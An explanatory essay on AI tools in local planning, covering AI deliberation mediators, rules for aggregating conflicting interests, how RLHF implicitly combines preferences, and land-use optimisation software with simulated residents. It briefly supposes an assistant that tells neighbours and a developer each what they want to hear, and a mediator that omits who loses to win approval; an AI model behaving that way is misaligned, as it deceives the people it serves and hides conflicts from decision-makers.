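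A resident who says that no sum of money would be enough may mean it or may be bargaining. An LLM cannot tell which from her letter, but her response to a firm offer would help to show which is true. In England, the developer would have to make that offer privately, and the council could not count it in favour of the scheme.

### What discussion changed in Montreal

Discussion can help separate misunderstandings from deeper conflicts. Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025), in *Negotiative Alignment*, studied this with 35 Montreal residents recruited through organisations serving wheelchair users, older people, LGBTQ people and recent immigrants. Only 12 of them took part in the main rating exercise. Each scored images of 20 streets from 1 to 4 for accessibility, inclusivity, aesthetics and practicality. They then met in three groups of three to five people to discuss the scores and negotiate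 shared ones.

The discussions cleared up some factual mistakes, such as whether a street had ramps, but disagreements rooted in identity or culture persisted. LGBTQ participants often liked lively streets with flags and other signs of welcome, while older participants tended to rate the same streets lower for noise and crowding. In a separate exercise, 17 participants ranked seven images on 12 criteria. Ranking exposed sharper conflicts than scoring because two streets could not share first place.

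The published scores only weakly support a clear division between facts and values. The agreed accessibility scores differed from the mean of the earlier scores by an average of 0.47 points, compared with 0.34 to 0.40 for the other criteria. Overlooking a ramp should matter most for accessibility, but two streets account for the whole difference. On Rue Commune, disabled participants had given accessibility a 1 ("inaccessible") and the average across the demographic groups was about 2.5, but the agreed score was 4. On Rue du Boree, disabled participants had given a 4, and the agreed score was 1.

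Somebody may have pointed out a ramp or a kerb, or the group that discussed the street may have included no wheelchair users. Either way, a council that received only the agreed score for Rue Commune would not know that anyone had found the street inaccessible.

The sample is also too small to show what any group in Montreal thinks. Each demographic group in the published scores had only two people, so one person's bad experience with a kerb could look like the view of disabled residents. The researchers deliberately left out a comparison group from the majority population.

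### A formula that gives dissenters more weight

Mushkani and colleagues propose an approach called negotiative alignment, in which an AI system keeps a record of disagreements and adjusts how much each group counts as it negotiates. They tried a simple version on the inclusivity scores for one street, Vivian Avenue. The six groups had given it 3, 2, 1.7, 2, 2 and 1.7, and each started with a weight of one sixth. The program calculated the weighted average, 2.07, and measured each group's distance from it. It then updated the weights:

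new weight = ½ × old weight + ½ × (group's distance / sum of all distances)

The LGBTQ group, which had given the 3, was furthest from the average, so its weight rose from 17% to 33% and the overall score rose to 2.22. When the participants discussed the street themselves, they agreed on 2.6.

The record of changing weights is useful because people can see when the system overrode a group and by how much. But the formula gives more weight to any group with an unusual score, whatever the reason for it. The disabled participants had given the street a 2, close to the average, and their weight fell from 17% to 10%. The formula also gives residents who understand it a reason to exaggerate. If the LGBTQ group had given a 4 instead of a 3, the simple average would have risen by 0.17, but the result after one update would have risen by 0.35.

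The researchers measured the scores and then ran this small program on them. They did not test negotiative alignment with residents or on a real planning decision. They suggest that LLMs could represent the groups and bargain with one another, but this is also only a proposal. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary bargaining rules assume all parties bargain on equal terms, which disadvantaged groups do not.

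### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published tests of an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher behind the name, argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

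1. About five people each write a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

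The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. In three further sets of groups, 64–68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one.

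The groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with a position, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rises when a minority gives up its view, and support for the majority position did grow. The follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), says participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, so they may have been persuaded. But they were discussing national policy and no decision depended on what they said, so a household about to lose its winter sun may be harder to persuade.

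To involve more people, the 2026 follow-up suggests seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the statements in two more rounds. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But a concern that only one person raises has to survive all three rounds, and if each round keeps 80% of such concerns, about half will reach the final statement.

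*Habermolt* (2026) explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, since many people lack the time to read and reply. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should inform people's choices, not make them. By that standard, a representative should not concede the top storey on a neighbour's behalf.

### Agreement that hides a loser

Critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas did not think people should structure a discussion to produce consensus. In planning, the danger is that a statement can win support by leaving out whatever divides people. Everyone in the terrace, the developer and a family on the waiting list might all endorse "new homes that respect the neighbours' light". The statement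 does not mention the top storey, so it does not reveal that either six gardens or five households will lose out.

Tessler and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, reasonably reply that common ground can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would show councillors what they still have to decide. They also found that the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight. They intend the statements as proposals for discussion, not as binding policy.

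This reply shows that an AI mediator can report a conflict, but it may not always do so. The system chooses statements by predicting how much people will like them, and naming the households that would lose their sun could make people less likely to vote for a statement. Its developers warn that in large groups the same approach might produce short, bland statements. Even if the system treats minorities in the group well, it cannot balance the interests of people who never wrote an opinion, such as most of the families who would rent the flats.

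A council could use a different tool, such as Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on short statements and shows where the groups disagree. If the council uses a mediator, it can require the final statement to list what each group in the stakeholder register would lose, even if that makes the statement less popular. It can also ask everyone who endorses the statement whether they think it allows the fifth storey. If their answers differ, they still disagree about the building despite endorsing the same wording.

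## Choosing a rule for combining conflicting interests

When interests are irreconcilable, somebody has to choose between them. An assistant that ranks the options needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences or scores into one choice or ranking. There are good arguments for several rules, and they can lead to different plans for the same site even when nobody disputes the facts.

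### Four plans for one field

In this invented example, a council owns a large field that people nearby use as a park. It is considering four plans, and its analysts have scored each one from 0 to 10 for the groups it affects.

| Plan | Neighbours | Renters in the town | Developer | Future residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the park | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 60 low-rise homes | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
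| C: 150 mid-rise homes | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| D: 260 homes in towers | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

All four plans are Pareto-efficient, because any switch from one to another makes at least one group worse off, so a tool that discards inefficient plans would keep all four. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, point out that a list of efficient options gives decision-makers no clear guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs. Decision-makers need a rule for that, but five reasonable calculations give different answers, and each of the four plans ranks first under at least one of them.

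| Calculation | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all four scores | 13 | 18 | 25 | 26 | D |
| Sum without future residents | 13 | 14 | 17 | 16 | C |
| Product of all four scores | 0 | 384 | 1,152 | 0 | C |
| Lowest of the four scores | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | B |
| Average of consultation respondents (70% neighbours, 30% renters) | 7.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 | A |

### Adding the scores

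The most familiar rule is the weighted sum:

total = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + w₄u₄

where u is a group's score and w is its weight. The equal sum sets every weight to 1 and picks D. Its best defence is that it counts every gain and loss in full, whoever experiences it. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people would choose this rule if they did not know who they would turn out to be, and someone with an equal chance of landing in any of the four groups would indeed expect the highest score under D. The main objection is that the sum ignores how the points are spread. Plan D leaves the neighbours with nothing, and a one-point lead over C is enough to justify that.

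The result also depends on whose interests the analysts count. D loses to C if they leave out future residents, and it loses by 19 to 16 if they leave out the developer's profit instead.

Adding the scores also assumes, less visibly, that one point means the same to every group. Suppose the analysts surveyed each group separately and then stretched its scores so that its favourite plan gets 10 and its least favourite gets 0. Only the renters' scores change, from 3, 4, 8 and 6 to 0, 2, 10 and 6. Plan C now totals 27 and D still totals 26, so the winner changes although nobody has changed their mind. Stretching the scores assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to every group, while leaving them alone assumes that renters have less at stake in this field. A survey cannot show which assumption is right, because people have no common unit for reporting how much they care.

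### Multiplying the scores

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the scores instead:

product = u₁ × u₂ × u₃ × u₄

Plan C has the highest product of the groups' scores, and it is the only plan that gives every group something and most groups a lot. Plans A and D are eliminated because each gives at least one group a zero, which makes the product zero. Unlike with the sum, the analysts do not need to know whether a neighbour's point is worth as much as a renter's, because doubling the neighbours' scores doubles every plan's product and leaves the order unchanged.

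Multiplying the scores requires knowing where zero is, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the neighbours' score for D were 2 instead of 0, D's product would be 1,200 and D would win. Nash's theory of bargaining measured each side's gain from what that side would have if the talks failed. Here that would presumably be A, with the field staying a park. Measured from A, the neighbours lose 4 points under B, 7 under C and 10 under D, so no plan improves on A for everyone, and no bargain exists unless somebody pays the neighbours.

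The choice of baseline therefore decides whether C or A wins. Starting from the present situation has a practical justification, since people have planned their lives around it. But it gives the strongest bargaining position to those who already benefit from that situation and leaves a family without a home with nothing to bargain with.

### Protecting the worst-off group

The maximin rule judges a plan by its lowest score:

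value = min(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄)

This rule picks B, where no group scores below 4. Its best-known defence draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. A heavy loss for a few people is also harder to accept than a small loss that everyone shares. To apply the rule, analysts need to know who is worse off than whom, but they do not need to know by how much.

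The main objection is how much the other groups can lose. Moving from C to B raises the neighbours' score from 3 to 6, but it lowers the renters' and future residents' scores by 4 points each and leaves the town with 90 fewer homes. The rule can also protect the wrong people, because these scores measure how well a plan suits a group, not how well its members live. The neighbours are the worst-off group under C even if they all own houses with gardens and the future residents now live in hostels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that Rawls applied his principle to primary goods, such as income and rights, not to welfare.

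A council that likes B might try to reach it by giving the neighbours more weight in the sum. This cannot work with any set of positive weights. Take 60% of each of A's scores and 40% of D's, which gives

0.6 × (10, 3, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 6, 10, 10) = (6, 4.2, 4, 4)

This mixture is as good as B for three groups and slightly better for renters, so its weighted total is always higher than B's. The mixture's total is an average of A's and D's totals, so at least one of those two plans must beat B. This holds even though nobody could build 60% of the park and 40% of the towers on the same site. If an assistant's only controls are sliders for the weights, it will never recommend B, the low-rise plan, and a councillor moving the sliders may conclude that no reasonable person could prefer it.

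### One formula for many rules

The sum, the product and the maximin rule belong to a single family, the generalised p-means. For n groups, the formula is

M(p) = [(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks plans the same way as the equal sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes the nth root of the Nash product, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Values between 0 and 1 give what philosophers call prioritarianism, in which an extra point counts for more when it goes to a group with a low score. When p is 0 or less, the formula needs every score to be above zero, so a plan that gives any group a zero has to count as zero overall.

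For the field, D wins only when p is above about 0.87. C wins when p is between about −3.6 and 0.87, and B wins below that range. Someone who cares even moderately about how the points are spread will therefore choose C, unless they care almost only about the lowest score.

Kim and colleagues developed algorithms that use this family to build a short list, or "portfolio", containing a nearly optimal option for every value of p. In one test, on choosing whom a health programme should contact, the algorithms produced three policies that affected age and education groups differently. For the field, C alone achieves at least 75% of the best available value whatever the value of p, and the better of B and C achieves at least 96%. A council with hundreds of layouts to consider could reasonably ask an assistant for such a list.

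With only four plans, the list could mislead. It would leave out D, which has the highest total, and A, which wins for no p because every rule in the family gives the four groups equal weight. Neighbours who found no park in the council's report would have good reason to suspect that someone had removed it.

### Counting responses and votes

Plan A wins when the council averages the scores of the people who responded to its consultation:

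average = 0.7 × neighbours' score + 0.3 × renters' score

The argument for this method is that it uses what people said rather than analysts' guesses about absent groups. But the 70% reflects who replied rather than who has the most at stake, and the method gives future residents no weight.

Voting rules use only the order in which people rank the plans, not scores. Nobody has to compare one person's loss with another's, and anyone can check the count, but a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

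Different voting rules can also give different results. Suppose each of the four groups casts one vote. Under plurality rule, which counts only first choices, D wins with two votes. Under the Borda count, which gives a plan four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last, C and D tie at 12 points. They also tie in a majority vote between the two.

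The Borda count is open to manipulation. If the neighbours pretend that C is their favourite, C beats D by 14 to 12, an outcome they prefer to the towers. If the developer pretends that C is its last choice, D wins instead. Parties can exaggerate scores in the same way. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every rule that always produces a single winner and allows three or more possible winners can be manipulated in some situations, unless one person dictates the result or the rule excludes some preferences in advance.

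Someone can also change the result by adding a plan. Suppose the developer submits plan E, an uglier version of D that every group ranks just below D. A first place is now worth five points, and D beats C by 16 to 14 instead of tying with it, even though no group has changed its mind about C or D. If an assistant uses a Borda count, the council should control which plans go into it.

### Arrow's theorem

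The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble is not peculiar to a few badly designed voting systems. His theorem concerns any rule that turns a finite number of people's rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
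- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

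If there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Majority voting can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. If three councillors rank three sites XYZ, YZX and ZXY, the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence, as plan E showed. If "fair" includes all five conditions, no supplier can guarantee a perfectly fair ranking from residents' rankings alone, however capable its model is.

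A council can reasonably give up some of the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not support the common conclusions that democratic choice is meaningless or that all rules are equally arbitrary. *Social Choice Theory* notes that almost all familiar voting methods for three or more options violate independence. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that economists should never have imposed this condition on ethical judgements, and that treating the theorem as a disturbing paradox put many of them off the subject.

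The council may not need a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, either. The plans for the field can be arranged in a line by number of homes, and each group likes a plan less the further it is from the group's favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences have this shape and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle and the median voter's favourite wins. If the neighbours, renters and developer have one vote each, the renters are in the middle and C wins. If everyone who responded to the consultation has a vote, A wins because most of them are neighbours. Black's result doesn't settle who should vote. It also may not apply if the plans differ in a second way, such as the share of homes at social rent.

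The other way out is to use more information than rankings contain. The sum, the product and the maximin rule all do this, so Arrow's theorem does not cover them. But Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains even with scores if one person's scores cannot be compared with another's. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that comparing people's well-being is the most promising escape. Asking people to grade plans as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible" and ranking the plans by their median grade also works, but only if people use the words in roughly the same way.

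Arrow thought comparisons between people's utilities made no sense. That seems too strict for planning, where officers routinely judge that losing a bedroom is worse than losing a parking space. Such judgements are easier to defend when they concern observable things, such as hours of sun or persons per room, than when they concern how strongly somebody feels. They are still value judgements, and every score in the example for the field depends on them.

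### The rule inside a language model

A planning assistant built on an LLM has a rule for combining people's preferences before the council adds one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company asks people which of two answers is better, fits a single set of scores to everyone's choices, and trains the model to give high-scoring answers. This method treats two people who disagree about tower blocks much like one person who answers inconsistently.

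*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that this procedure implicitly combines people's preferences by Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing a colour. Three prefer blue to red and red to green, while two prefer red to green and green to blue. Red wins seven of the pairwise comparisons and blue wins six, so training favours red although a majority would put blue first. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but it can be defended because nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. The more serious problem is that few people who use such a model know that anyone chose a rule for combining preferences. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that, in machine learning generally, the formula a system is trained to optimise acts as an implicit rule of this kind.

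Pairwise choices also lose information about how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible damage. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(x) − u(y)]))

where β measures how reliably people choose the option they like more. At β = 0 they choose at random.

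Suppose 20 people in 100 would gain 1 from plan X and nothing from plan Y, while the other 80 would gain 0.1 from Y and nothing from X. The average gain is 0.2 from X and 0.08 from Y. If β is 5, each of the 20 chooses X about 99% of the time, and each of the 80 chooses Y about 62% of the time. Overall, X wins

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 50%

of the comparisons. The plans look equally good, although X does two and a half times as much good on average. More respondents would not help, because a town in which nobody cared either way would produce the same 50%.

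Gölz and colleagues call the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average a method delivers its distortion. They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. At β = 5 this is about 2.5. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves that limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. For the Borda count, they could guarantee only the square of the limit, about 6.4, and they proved that its worst case is above 2.5.

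RLHF can do much worse when trainers also keep the model close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, because it fits its scores mainly to the pairs that people compare most often. Suppose most comparisons involve plan C, which then turns out to be unaffordable. The remaining plans' scores would mostly reflect how often people preferred them to C, so they would be a poor guide to choosing between those plans.

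These are worst cases, not measurements of any product, and companies also train models in other ways. The definition of distortion relies on a value judgement too. It treats the highest average utility as the ideal and puts everyone's utility on the same 0-to-1 scale, so a method with no distortion would still leave the neighbours with nothing if that raised the average.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, get better results by giving different groups different answers. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This makes sense for coffee, because people can drink different cups, but the field can have only one plan. An assistant that praised the park to neighbours and the towers to the developer might please more of its users,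 but it would only hide the conflict from them.

Experiments suggest that LLMs tend to put total welfare ahead of equality when they allocate resources. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o rarely chose the allocation with the least inequality and favoured total welfare unless the researchers explicitly asked for fairness. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 LLMs distribute tasks, treated as job opportunities, among 12 recipients of differing ability. They concluded that most of the models were strongly utilitarian, meaning that they put total output ahead of equality.

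On a less flattering reading of the researchers' figures, the models gave up a good deal of equality for only part of the available efficiency. On a scale where 1 means perfectly equal shares, they scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while assigning tasks at random scored 0.82. Their output per unit of cost was at most 69, compared with 122 for a simple rule that always used the best performers. On the researchers' combined measure, random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models.

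The recipients were smaller LLMs, and newer allocators may do better, so these scores are weak evidence of how a current assistant would share out homes. The instability is more relevant, since limits on answer length made the allocations less equal and prompts containing threats or temptations made them more equal. An officer who asks which plan is "best" and a colleague who asks which is "fairest" may therefore get different recommendations without seeing that the assistant applied different rules.

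### Should the assistant choose?

A council could have its assistant apply one rule to every case, so that similar cases get similar treatment. Applicants could predict the result, and an officer with forty extensions to assess would not have to decide again how to weigh the interests in each. A fixed rule is also harder to bend towards whoever complains most than one that changes from case to case. But the example of the field gives no reason to think that a supplier has found the right rule, and a council that accepts the default lets the supplier make the council's value judgements. One rule is most suitable for small, frequent decisions where the council has openly adopted it as policy.

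Elected councillors could also choose the rule. Unlike a supplier, they answer to voters, and unlike an officer, they have a mandate to settle disputes about values. If they choose after seeing the table for the field, however, a councillor who wants the park is likely to favour averaging consultation responses because that rule supports the park. If they choose before seeing any results, they may commit themselves to consequences they did not foresee. They could try each rule on ten old cases first and then adopt one for future cases. Future residents from outside the town would still have no vote in the choice. English law prevents a council from following a policy so rigidly that it ignores the merits of a particular case, so councillors would need to be able to depart from the rule and give reasons.

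The assistant could instead present several answers without combining them. This is close to what AI researchers call pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes models that present the range of reasonable answers, models that answer from a perspective the user selects, and models whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. The first approach suits planning well because the assistant can name the rule behind each plan. The second lets a councillor ask how the plans compare if the worst-off group comes first. The third is a poor fit because an assistant that recommended the park to 70% of the people who asked would only reflect who took part in the consultation.

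The Montreal study by Mushkani and colleagues gives a practical reason to keep answers separate, because a single score for a street could hide that wheelchair users found it inaccessible.

Presenting several answers, however, still leaves the council to decide, and the field remains a park in the meantime. The neighbours keep their 10 points, while the developer and future residents stay at zero. If the council waits ten years before building plan C, the delay loses 1,500 household-years of housing (150 homes for ten years). Acting only when everyone agrees is also an aggregation rule. *Social Choice Theory* describes unanimity rules of this kind, which give every individual a veto and either leave disputed options unranked or treat them as equally good. In planning, this veto lets anyone who benefits from the status quo block change without taking part in the process.

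The council can build on a park later, but it is unlikely ever to turn 260 occupied flats back into a park. That is a reason to delay if specific evidence is on its way, such as a flood survey due in the spring, but it does not justify waiting for a disagreement about values to go away.

For a site as contested as this field, the assistant should probably show all four plans with the rule that favours each. An officer should then recommend one and explain why, and the councillors should vote by a date they set at the start. A developer who has applied for permission can appeal if the council takes too long, but when the council owns the land and nobody has applied, the only deadline is one the council sets itself.

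## Checking what plan-generating software optimises and whom its simulated residents represent

Councillors can choose only among the plans somebody has drawn, and software can now draw a layout in under a second. Such a program searches for the layout that scores highest on a formula called its objective function. Losses the formula leaves out do not affect the program's choice. If a supplier reports that its layout is 15% better than the best human design, the council needs to know what the percentage measures and who chose that measure.

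### Planning software before AI

Older planning support systems mostly forecast or compare outcomes and leave people to choose the plan. UrbanSim, which Paul Waddell and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, simulates how a city region might grow. Analysts enter data on land, buildings, households and jobs, along with zoning rules, travel times and forecasts of total population and employment. The program simulates which households and firms move, where they go, what developers build and how prices change. Analysts can run it with and without a new rail line and compare the resulting maps of homes, jobs and prices.

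Richard Klosterman designed a simpler program, What if?, in the same decade. Users choose and weight the factors that affect how suitable land is for each use, such as slope, flood risk and distance from a road. They also enter how much land each use will need and which uses get land first. The program assigns each use to the most suitable land and produces maps and tables for each scenario. Because users set the weights, a resident at a workshop can ask for a different one and see how the map changes. But a dry meadow beside a road will score well for housing unless somebody adds a factor for its use by walkers.

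In 1973 the planning scholar Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", an attack on the urban models that American planners had built in the previous decade. Lee listed seven "sins" of these models: they were built to do too much at once, gave results too coarse to be useful, needed enormous amounts of data, often behaved differently from the theory behind them, were too complicated to follow, suffered from quirks in how computers calculate, and cost too much. Lee advised starting from a particular policy problem and building the simplest model that helps with it. Cheaper computing has since removed much of the cost, but it has also made complicated models easier to build.

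Planners also seldom used the systems that researchers built for them. Guido Vonk, Stan Geertman and Paul Schot reported in 2005 that many planners did not know which systems were available, had little experience with them and had little intention of starting to use them. Later research in the Netherlands found that planners considered the models opaque and hard to use in a discussion. A program that produces a finished plan takes less effort to use, so it may spread more easily, but it is no less opaque and gives the user fewer chances to notice its assumptions.

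### Reading an objective function

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program to lay out land by itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high ones. The researchers tested theirs on two real districts of Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, of about four square kilometres each. It works like this:

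1. The program starts with a map that keeps the existing roads and homes and marks most other land as vacant.
2. It places facilities one at a time, in a fixed order that begins with hospitals and schools.
3. It scores the finished layout.
4. It adjusts its choices and starts again. Training took about 48 hours and more than a million layouts.

The score for land use is

score = α × Service + Ecology

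Service is the share of five kinds of facility (for education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment) that a residential block has within 500 metres, averaged across blocks. Ecology is the share of the residential area close to a park or open space. Both run from 0 to 1, and α is the weight on service. When the program plans a new settlement, it also lays out roads and scores them for density and connectivity.

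Suppose layout X scores 0.80 for services and 0.60 for ecology, while layout Y scores 0.60 and 0.85. Y has the higher total when α, the weight on services, is 1 (1.45 to 1.40), but X does when α is 2 (2.20 to 2.05). The ranking changes at α = 1.25, so anyone who sets α above that has chosen X, even if they have never seen it. The formula also has the limits of any weighted sum, such as ignoring how unevenly the gains are distributed.

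The measures also involve choices. A block 490 metres from a clinic counts as fully served, while one 510 metres away counts as not served at all. The service score gives every residential block equal weight, whether it has 50 residents or 2,000.

Researchers or planners also set the number of facilities before the program starts. When Zheng and colleagues raised the number from two of each kind to four, the share of residential blocks near a given service rose from about 30% to about 55%. By comparison, the program scored 13.6% higher on services and 15.4% higher on ecology in Dahongmen than the best of eight experienced human planners. The decision to pay for four schools instead of two may therefore affect residents more than the decision about where to put them.

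The researchers also produced a "life-circle" plan that emphasised services and a "green" plan that emphasised parks. The first scored 0.71 for services and 0.60 for ecology, and the second scored 0.43 and 0.89. The comparison shows a council how far the same program's plans can shift towards services or ecology, but not how much of that shift is due to α alone, because the researchers also changed the required numbers of facilities and parks.

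The eight human planners may have accepted lower scores to gain qualities the formula leaves out, so the researchers also asked 100 postgraduate-level designers to choose between unlabelled human and AI plans in ten pairs. The votes were fairly close for most pairs, though the AI plans won two of them by 76 to 24 and 85 to 15. This is decent evidence that the layouts look professional, but none of the voters had to live or trade in the two districts.

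The formula contains no term for anyone who owns or uses the "vacant" land. A warehouse can become a park without lowering the score, although its owner loses a building and its staff may lose their jobs. Because the homes are fixed, the program also cannot help anyone who needs one. For the car park near the station, it could propose a clinic or a garden but not the flats. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real planning has to consider land ownership, rights of way, segregation and gentrification, and they describe the program as an assistant to human planners.

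Later programs use similar methods for other goals. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) maximises the estimated value of ecosystem services, and reports that an earlier program for Hangzhou cut carbon emissions by up to 15% compared with baseline layouts. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans land use and public transport together. These aims are all reasonable, but a program designed for one of them will not account for rising rents unless somebody adds rents to the formula.

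### Agents that vote for interest groups

In *AI Agent as Urban Planner*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2023) tried to build conflicting interests into the program itself. They used data on 749 plots in Kendall Square, a technology district in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Software agents represent planners, developers, and residents with low, middle and high incomes. The agents vote on the new use of each plot that is due for change and learn which votes earn the highest reward.

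Part of each agent's reward comes from this table, in which 1 means the greatest expected benefit and 0 means none.

| Agent | Homes | Offices | Green space | Shops | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low-income residents | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middle-income residents | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High-income residents | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

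The table gives low-income residents no benefit from homes and the greatest possible benefit from offices. Qian and colleagues report no survey behind these numbers. The table also does not separate affordable homes from expensive ones. The zero could be defended on the grounds that new flats in a technology district would be too expensive for people on low incomes, but that is a reason to list the two kinds of home separately. With a single category, the agent for the people most likely to need a cheap flat gains nothing directly by voting for one.

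The full reward is

reward = β₁ × own interest + β₂ × local interest + β₃ × district performance + β₄ × equity

The paper gives no values for the four weights, so a reader cannot tell how much equity matters relative to self-interest. Equity here means that the three income groups win similar numbers of votes. A plan in which each group wins 5 votes therefore gets a perfect equity score, while one in which they win 10, 12 and 14 gets a worse score, even though every group gets more of what it voted for.

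Voting raised the score for district performance to 1.019, from 1.018 in a program where the planner alone decided. The measure of inequality fell by 14%, but a much simpler system in which each agent voted for its own favourite use came within 2% of that result. The plan turned the middle of Kendall Square into continuous green space and put shops on vacant plots in the residential north. The paper reports a 167% rise in "sustainability", which it defines as the density of green and commercial space. It also reports improved satisfaction across demographic groups, but it measured this only for software agents with preferences from the table.

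*A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (Gao, 2025) is more open about the weights. It describes a city-building game in which agents spend money and reputation on projects such as houses, parks and flood barriers. In a version based on Tatsumi, a waterfront area of Tokyo, the "interest-driven" player puts 60% of its weight on its own resources and 20% each on the state of the neighbourhood and its resilience. The "altruistic" player puts 60% on the neighbourhood, and the "environment-focused" player puts 60% on resilience. Anyone can look up and dispute these weights, and a person can take over one of the players to see what happens.

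Over 10,000 simulated games, the trained players scored an average of 452, compared with 357 for players who moved at random. Greenery and flood resistance improved, while vitality and density fell. Gao reports both losses in the paper's summary. Houses raise density in the game, so the losses would matter a great deal to somebody looking for a flat, but none of the players represents that person. The four characters differ in how selfish or public-spirited they are, not in whether they rent, own or have no home.

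### Satisfaction without residents

LLMs let researchers replace a table of preferences with agents that talk. *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou and Jin, 2024) describes a system that creates 1,000 simulated residents for each of the two Beijing districts. Each resident is an LLM, GPT-3.5, prompted to answer as a person with a given profile, with age, education level and family size drawn from census data. GPT-4V, a larger model that can read maps, acts as the planner and proposes a layout. The residents discuss it in four neighbourhood meetings. In each of three rounds, 50 of them speak and the others receive a summary. The planner then revises the layout.

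The system reached a satisfaction score of 0.787 in Huilongguan. To calculate this score, the researchers had each simulated resident list the three to five land uses it needed most, then measured what share of them the plan put within 500 metres of its home. The plan therefore supplied 78.7% of what the LLM had said its characters needed, but the score doesn't include any real resident's opinion of the plan.

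Satisfaction and inclusion, a related score for disadvantaged groups, fell by 4–6% without the discussion and by 5–8% without the personal profiles. This is evidence that the planner used what the agents said, but not that real residents would have said the same.

The inclusion score is also an average, so it can hide poor results for a small group. The agents with special backgrounds were 10 older people living alone, 10 families with a sick member, and 50 each of families with young children, families with schoolchildren, newcomers to Beijing and office workers. If the score of 0.773 covers all 220, the 10 older people could have had none of their needs met while the other 210 agents had an average of 81% met.

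The simulated residents could ask only for kinds of land use, so none could ask for lower rent. Dahongmen has homes mixed with shops, warehouses and rental compounds, but the system treated land as vacant unless it was residential or major green space. Zhou and Jin say they left out ownership and development costs.

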